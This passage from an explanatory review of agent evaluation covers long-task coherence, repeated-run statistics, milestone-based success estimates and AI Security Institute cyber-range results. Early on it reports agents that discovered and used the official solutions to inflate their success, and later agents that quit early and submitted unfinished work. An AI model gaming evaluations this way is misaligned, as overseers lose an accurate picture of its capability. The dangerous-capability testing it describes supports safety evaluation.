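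The result also depends on how much history the agent keeps. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the system regularly summarised older work. When the researchers raised the limit to a million tokens, so that nearly everything stayed in context, Opus scored 7.1 points lower than in its separate runs and DeepSeek scored 15.1 points lower. A coherence score therefore reflects both the model and its memory system.

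A long history can also help an agent. In a pilot run with a faulty setup, agents discovered on early issues that they could look up the official solutions, and by the third issue they were solving everything. So a rising success rate can mean that the agent has learned to cheat.

### Declines that do not identify a cause

Many studies show that agents do worse on longer tasks without separating the possible reasons. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, gave language models written descriptions of mazes with locked doors and asked for the full list of moves. The share of perfect solutions fell with the number of moves *L* roughly as

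*P*(*L*) = exp(−*L*/*L*₀),

where *L*₀ is the length at which success has dropped to about 37%. It was 85.7 moves for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The models did not make independent errors at a steady rate, even though a constant success rate per move (about 98.8% for Gemini) would produce exactly this curve. A first error at an early move, such as the fifth, was much more likely in an 80-move maze than in a 20-move one. With a constant rate, Gemini would get through the first five moves 94% of the time in both.

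The smooth curve is misleading because it compares only the totals for different mazes. A model that fails early in long mazes can have the same total as one whose errors are spread evenly. A gradual loss of coherence doesn't explain the early errors either, because four earlier moves are not a long history. Ramezanali and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to plan the whole route. The models had no tools and no feedback between moves, so the result may not apply to agents.

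*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 business tasks whose reference solutions ranged from about 64,000 to a million tokens of tool use. The average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close on the smallest tasks, at 95.5% and 92.3%, but completed 73.4% and 21.3% of goals on the largest.

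These figures show a large decline, so results on small tasks are a poor guide to results on large ones. They don't isolate the effect of lost coherence, because the larger tasks also had more steps that depended on earlier results. Part of the decline also came from agents that stopped early. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and left more than half of its allowed tool calls unused.

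Stopping early can look like a collapse in ability. Suppose an agent passes 95% of the steps it attempts but quits after five of ten. If the evaluator counts the remaining steps as failures, the agent's uniform mean is 0.48 and its linearly weighted mean is 0.26, even though its success rate on attempted steps stayed at 95%. Before working on the agent's memory, its developer should find out why it quits.

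There is some evidence that lost information mattered too. When a step needed an earlier result that was still in the agent's context, the first submission passed 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% when the system had removed that result to save space. After further attempts, the rates rose to 91.8% and 89.8%, so the agents could usually recover what they had lost. These are associations, and steps that rely on older results may be harder for other reasons.

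The largest of these studies is *Beyond pass@1*, with 23,392 runs by ten models on 396 tasks. It sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person, and scores each run with a "graceful degradation score",

GDS = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is again the outcome of subtask *i*, and the weights reflect importance and add up to 1. In one task, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, a working fix 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that does only the first two scores 0.60.

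| Type of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The score halved on software and hardly changed on documents. But the columns contain different tasks, so the longer tasks may be harder at every step. The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of the length of the agent's history, since some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. Comparing subtasks within a run doesn't help either, because the benchmark lists them from easiest to hardest, so even a perfectly coherent agent's scores would decline. A fixed budget of input tokens may also have cut off more of the long runs.

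*Beyond pass@1* claims that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. It treats a long task as four short ones, so Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks, should complete 0.758⁴ = 33% of long ones. It completed only 22.2%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks, while six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, which the paper counts as two short ones. The prediction depends so heavily on how many short tasks each longer task counts as that it can't establish a loss of coherence.

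The study also tries to detect incoherence from how varied the agent's tool calls are within a window of five. It reports a "meltdown" when the variety rises above a threshold, which in practice requires at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that sensibly searches, reads, edits and tests would therefore be flagged, while one that repeats the same call forever would not. The study reported meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs, although DeepSeek was among the best models on those tasks. It never checked the measure against runs that people had judged to be incoherent, so a reported meltdown is weak evidence that the agent lost coherence.

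### Repeated runs

A single run can't show whether a failure was systematic or random. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of a set of tasks, while another has a 50% chance on every task. With one attempt per task, both score about 50%. With three attempts per task, the share of tasks solved every time is 50% for the first agent and about 12.5% for the second.

Repeating a series also helps identify the cause of failures. If an agent fails at the seventh step in every repeat, that step is probably too hard for it, or an earlier step reliably causes the failure. If its failures fall at random positions, it is making ordinary slips. If they cluster at the end even when the evaluator reorders the steps, a loss of coherence becomes the more likely explanation.

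To estimate the chance that *k* attempts all succeed, an evaluator can make *N* attempts and count the successes, *c*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) analyses the standard estimate, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With three successes in five attempts, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 3/10 = 0.30. Squaring the success rate gives 0.36, and this method overestimates the chance on average.

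In *No Reset*, the chance that every attempt succeeds fell in eight of the nine comparisons when tasks came in sequence. GPT-5.4's average success rate on phone tasks that change something fell by only 2.7 points, but the share it completed in all five attempts, which can't be measured with one attempt per task, fell from 47.4% to 33.7%.

Froger and colleagues highlight a similar result for GPT-5.4 on software issues, but the reported figures are inconsistent. In sequence, the model reportedly solved 60.2% of the issues at least once and 36.9% in all three attempts. The remaining 23.3% that it solved at least once were solved at most twice each, so the average success rate could be no higher than 52.4%, but the reported average is 53.6%.

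More attempts at the same tasks don't replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

variance = (*τ*² + *v*/*N*) / *M*,

where *M* is the number of tasks, *N* is the number of attempts at each, *τ*² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and *v* is the average chance variation in a single attempt. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks gave 0.025, which would make small differences between agents look far more certain than they are.

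The same caution applies to steps within a run, because one early mistake can affect many later results. Froger and colleagues therefore treat each complete sequence as one unit when they calculate the uncertainty of their sequential results. For the software issues, that leaves 11 independent units instead of 420.

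## Does partial progress predict complete success?

An agent that passes six of ten subtasks has failed the task, but its score may show how close it is to succeeding. Evaluators care most about this when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, because they want a warning before any agent succeeds.

Another concern is that successes may be too rare to show up in a test. An agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly fail all of 100 test runs, but would succeed about five times in 50,000 attempts after release. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a success, which is impractical if each takes hours. Intermediate steps are easier to measure because agents pass them far more often.

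### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed a way to estimate the rate of complete success from milestones. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator prepares a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete and measures how often the agent reaches the next. The estimate is the product of these rates:

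P(success) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁),

where P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the chance of reaching milestone 2 given that milestone 1 is complete. Here is an invented example with 100 trials per milestone.

| Milestone | Already complete at the start | Successes in 100 trials | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 8% |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 25 | 2% |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.2% |

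The estimated success rate is one in 500. At that rate, there is an 82% chance that 100 full runs would all fail. The 400 milestone trials take about as much work as 100 full runs if the milestones are equally long, and they also show that the fourth milestone is the hardest.

The estimate is also much more precise. With *N* trials per milestone, its variance divided by the square of the true rate is approximately (1/*N*) Σ (1/*p*ᵢ − 1), where *p*ᵢ is the success rate at milestone *i*. For *N* full runs with success rate *p*, the same ratio is (1/*N*)(1/*p* − 1). In the example, the sum over milestones is 1.5 + 4 + 3 + 9 = 17.5, while 1/*p* − 1 is 499, so an evaluator would need about 2,850 full runs to match the precision of the milestone estimate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone sum is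 never larger than 1/*p* − 1.

If the agent never reaches one of the milestones, the method has little data, so Phuong and colleagues bring in an expert. At each step the model writes several possible actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and the expert picks the first that would make progress. Picking option *i* multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/[*i*(*i* + 1)], so each step at least halves the estimate, even if the model would have chosen correctly by itself. Højmark and colleagues tested this on a trivial task in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert method estimated a success rate of 0.4% because it halved the estimate eight times.

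### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough to check the estimates. The tasks involved programming, logic and arithmetic, and later parts of each task depended on earlier ones. Agents based on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. After the first milestone, each attempt at a milestone started from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one.

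The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. The strict grade required the agent to submit the right value at every milestone, in order, as well as the right final answer. The outcome grade required only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict grade | Full runs, outcome grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 30% | 40% |
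| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |

The measured rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task under the strict grade, but on seven under the outcome grade. Two of those seven were misses of less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance because a rate measured from 100 full runs is also imprecise. But the milestone estimate was below the outcome rate on all ten tasks, and by more than 35 points on the scavenger hunt and the freon task.

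On average, the estimates were 13.8 points below the outcome rates but only 1.7 points below the strict grades. The remaining 12.1 points come from runs that reached the right final answer without submitting every intermediate value correctly and in order. Multiplying the rates therefore worked fairly well on these tasks, and most of the error came from treating the milestones as required.

Højmark and colleagues explain that a fixed sequence of milestones covers only some of the ways to succeed. Their tasks favoured the method because the tasks were highly sequential. An agent can fix five unrelated bugs in 120 different orders, but a list of milestones would credit only one. Some of the successful runs may also have merely skipped an intermediate submission, so part of the shortfall may come from how the experiment recorded progress.

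In a safety test, underestimating an agent's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes a capable agent look harmless. The method is better suited to tasks with practically only one route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of the tasks Phuong and colleagues used.

### Shared causes and imperfect starting states

Even when the milestones are compulsory, the product can be wrong if the prepared states differ from those the agent would reach on its own. Suppose an agent starts with a good approach half the time and a bad one the other half. With the good approach it passes each of four milestones 90% of the time, and with the bad one 10%. Its true rate of complete success is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2 = 33%.

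If every trial starts from a neutral state, where the agent chooses its approach again, the agent passes each milestone 50% of the time. The product of the four pass rates is then 0.5⁴ = 6%, about a fifth of the true rate of 33%. If each trial continues from one of the agent's own attempts that passed the earlier milestones, the pass rates are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, because most of those attempts use the good approach. The product of these rates is 33%, which matches the true rate.

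A prepared state can also make the estimate too high. In the example with a success rate of one in 500, a human-written solution to the first three milestones might be cleaner than the agent's own. If the agent would pass the last milestone 10% of the time from the human's solution but only 2% of the time from its own, its true success rate is one in 2,500. But an agent may instead do worse with a human's solution, because it has to work out how somebody else's code is organised.

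In the agent-script task, the estimate depended heavily on the starting state. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and continuing from those solutions gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The strict rate of 1% lies between the two, but it comes from one success in 100 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the result doesn't show which starting state was better.

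Having only seven solutions to continue from is a problem in itself. If one in ten of the agent's solutions is good enough to build on, there is a 48% chance that a set of seven contains none. Running 100 trials of the second milestone doesn't help, because they all start from the same seven solutions. A confidence interval that treats those trials as independent will be too narrow.

### Steady improvement and sudden success

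Complete success can also be hard to predict from one model to the next. Researchers had noticed that small language models scored near zero on some tasks while larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jump often comes from the scoring. If a numerical answer counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement in per-digit accuracy can look like a sudden jump. The digits are like the subtasks of a long task scored by complete success.

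"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by counting the changes needed to correct each one. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size. The paper also found that smaller models that appeared to have a success rate of zero on a small test set had low but nonzero success rates on larger ones.

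One objection is that the sudden change in complete success may be what matters in practice. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a company defending its network needs to know when an agent can complete an attack. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that nothing abrupt happened inside the model, what people can do with it may still change abruptly. In that case, a partial score is useful only if it shows roughly when the change will come.

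Recent evidence is mixed on whether partial progress predicts complete success. In the programming tests by Feng and colleagues, the partial score did not reflect how much feedback raised the pass rate.

Measures of progress can also give the wrong pace. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months for cybersecurity tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, 5.9-fold. Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections. The measure correctly showed that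 capability was growing, but a defender who planned around the first estimate would have expected much slower growth.

### DeepRed's checkpoints

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable computer. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark of ten such challenges. Each has a single solution path, and the researchers turned a published solution into an ordered list of checkpoints. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent reaches. Each of ten models attempted every challenge three times, with up to 60 steps per run.

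The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%. The next four scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent had captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so a metric that counted only complete success would have given them all a zero.

The paper doesn't report how many runs captured the final flag in the main experiment, but the average scores set an upper limit. A run that solves a challenge scores 100%, so the share of solved runs can't exceed the average score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max could have solved the challenge in anywhere from 0% to 35% of its runs, and the weakest model in 0% to 5%.

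The course of the runs suggests that partial progress was a poor predictor of complete success. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed, and others started over several times. Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute many of these failures to poor planning and weak use of memory rather than a lack of security knowledge. If an agent struggles to keep track of what it has found, it may therefore start reaching the early checkpoints in every run and still be no closer to finishing than it was a few months earlier.

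The scores also depend on automatic judgments. One model summarises the record of each run, and another decides from the summary which checkpoints the agent reached, so a poor summary can hide evidence of progress from the judge. The researchers compared the verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of humans averaged 0.78, and the best combination of models reached 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was below zero whichever of the four models judged them.

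DeepRed provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026 because it excluded expensive ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges in tests by the AI Security Institute. No model had solved a challenge at that difficulty before April 2025.

### Steps completed on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an agent must carry out a series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of full solves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview also attempted the range, but Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports only their full solves.

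| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full solves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |

In this case, the partial score was an early sign of complete success. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts but got halfway on average, and the next leading Anthropic model completed the range. The complete-success counts alone were much less informative, because even with a true success rate of 20%, Opus would have failed all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

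Average step counts can give a rough forecast of how often an agent will complete the whole task. If the agent must pass the steps in order and has the same chance of passing each one, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and full solves in about 22% of runs. An average of 22 implies about 97.6% per step and full solves in about 46% of runs. Both forecasts were too high, as the observed full-solve rates were 0% and 30%. With only ten runs per model, the differences could be chance, but they could also mean that a few steps are much harder than the rest.

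Mythos averaged 22 steps, but its runs were uneven. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for Opus. This comparison is unfair to Mythos because it leaves out its three best runs and none of Opus's, but it shows that 22 steps was not a typical result. Most of the gain in the average came from the three complete runs.

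A low step count can understate an agent's ability when an early obstacle keeps it from reaching later steps. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The institute therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at the industrial part. The later version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

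Step counts also depend on how much computation the evaluator allows. Mythos Preview was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens, and the AI Security Institute expected it to get further with more. The agents in DeepRed mostly stopped making progress well before their limit. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by reporting how progress changes with the budget. If two agents have the same score, the one still improving when the budget runs out deserves more concern than the one that stalled early.

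### When every run succeeds

The AI Security Institute predicted in its report on Mythos Preview that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and it then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Constantin (2026) gives the counts in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

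| Model | Full solves | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, counted only as zeros, provided no basis for predicting that the next model would succeed every time. Progress on The Last Ones also didn't show how long a better-protected network would last, because a step count only measures progress through one particular range.

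When every run succeeds, the step count and complete-success rate are both at their maximum, so neither can show which model is better. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and 11 in 11 with about 76%. The two models still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra 2.8 times as fast and 2.6 times as cheap as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's success rate also excludes runs that did not finish, so its true rate could be lower if harder runs were more likely to be cut short.

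A perfect score on this range doesn't mean that the models would succeed against any company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The next test should include defenders who respond, and its score should record whether they noticed the agent.

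Partial progress was most useful before the first full solve, when agents were getting deep into a task and still improving with more computation. It was misleading when agents collected early checkpoints and then stalled, as in DeepRed, or when success didn't require the milestones the evaluator had chosen. It can also mislead when the last requirement needs different skills from the earlier ones, as METR found with code that passed the tests but wasn't ready to merge. Evaluators can guard against a false sense of safety by doing some full runs alongside the milestone trials, because a single full success can show that a very low estimate is wrong.
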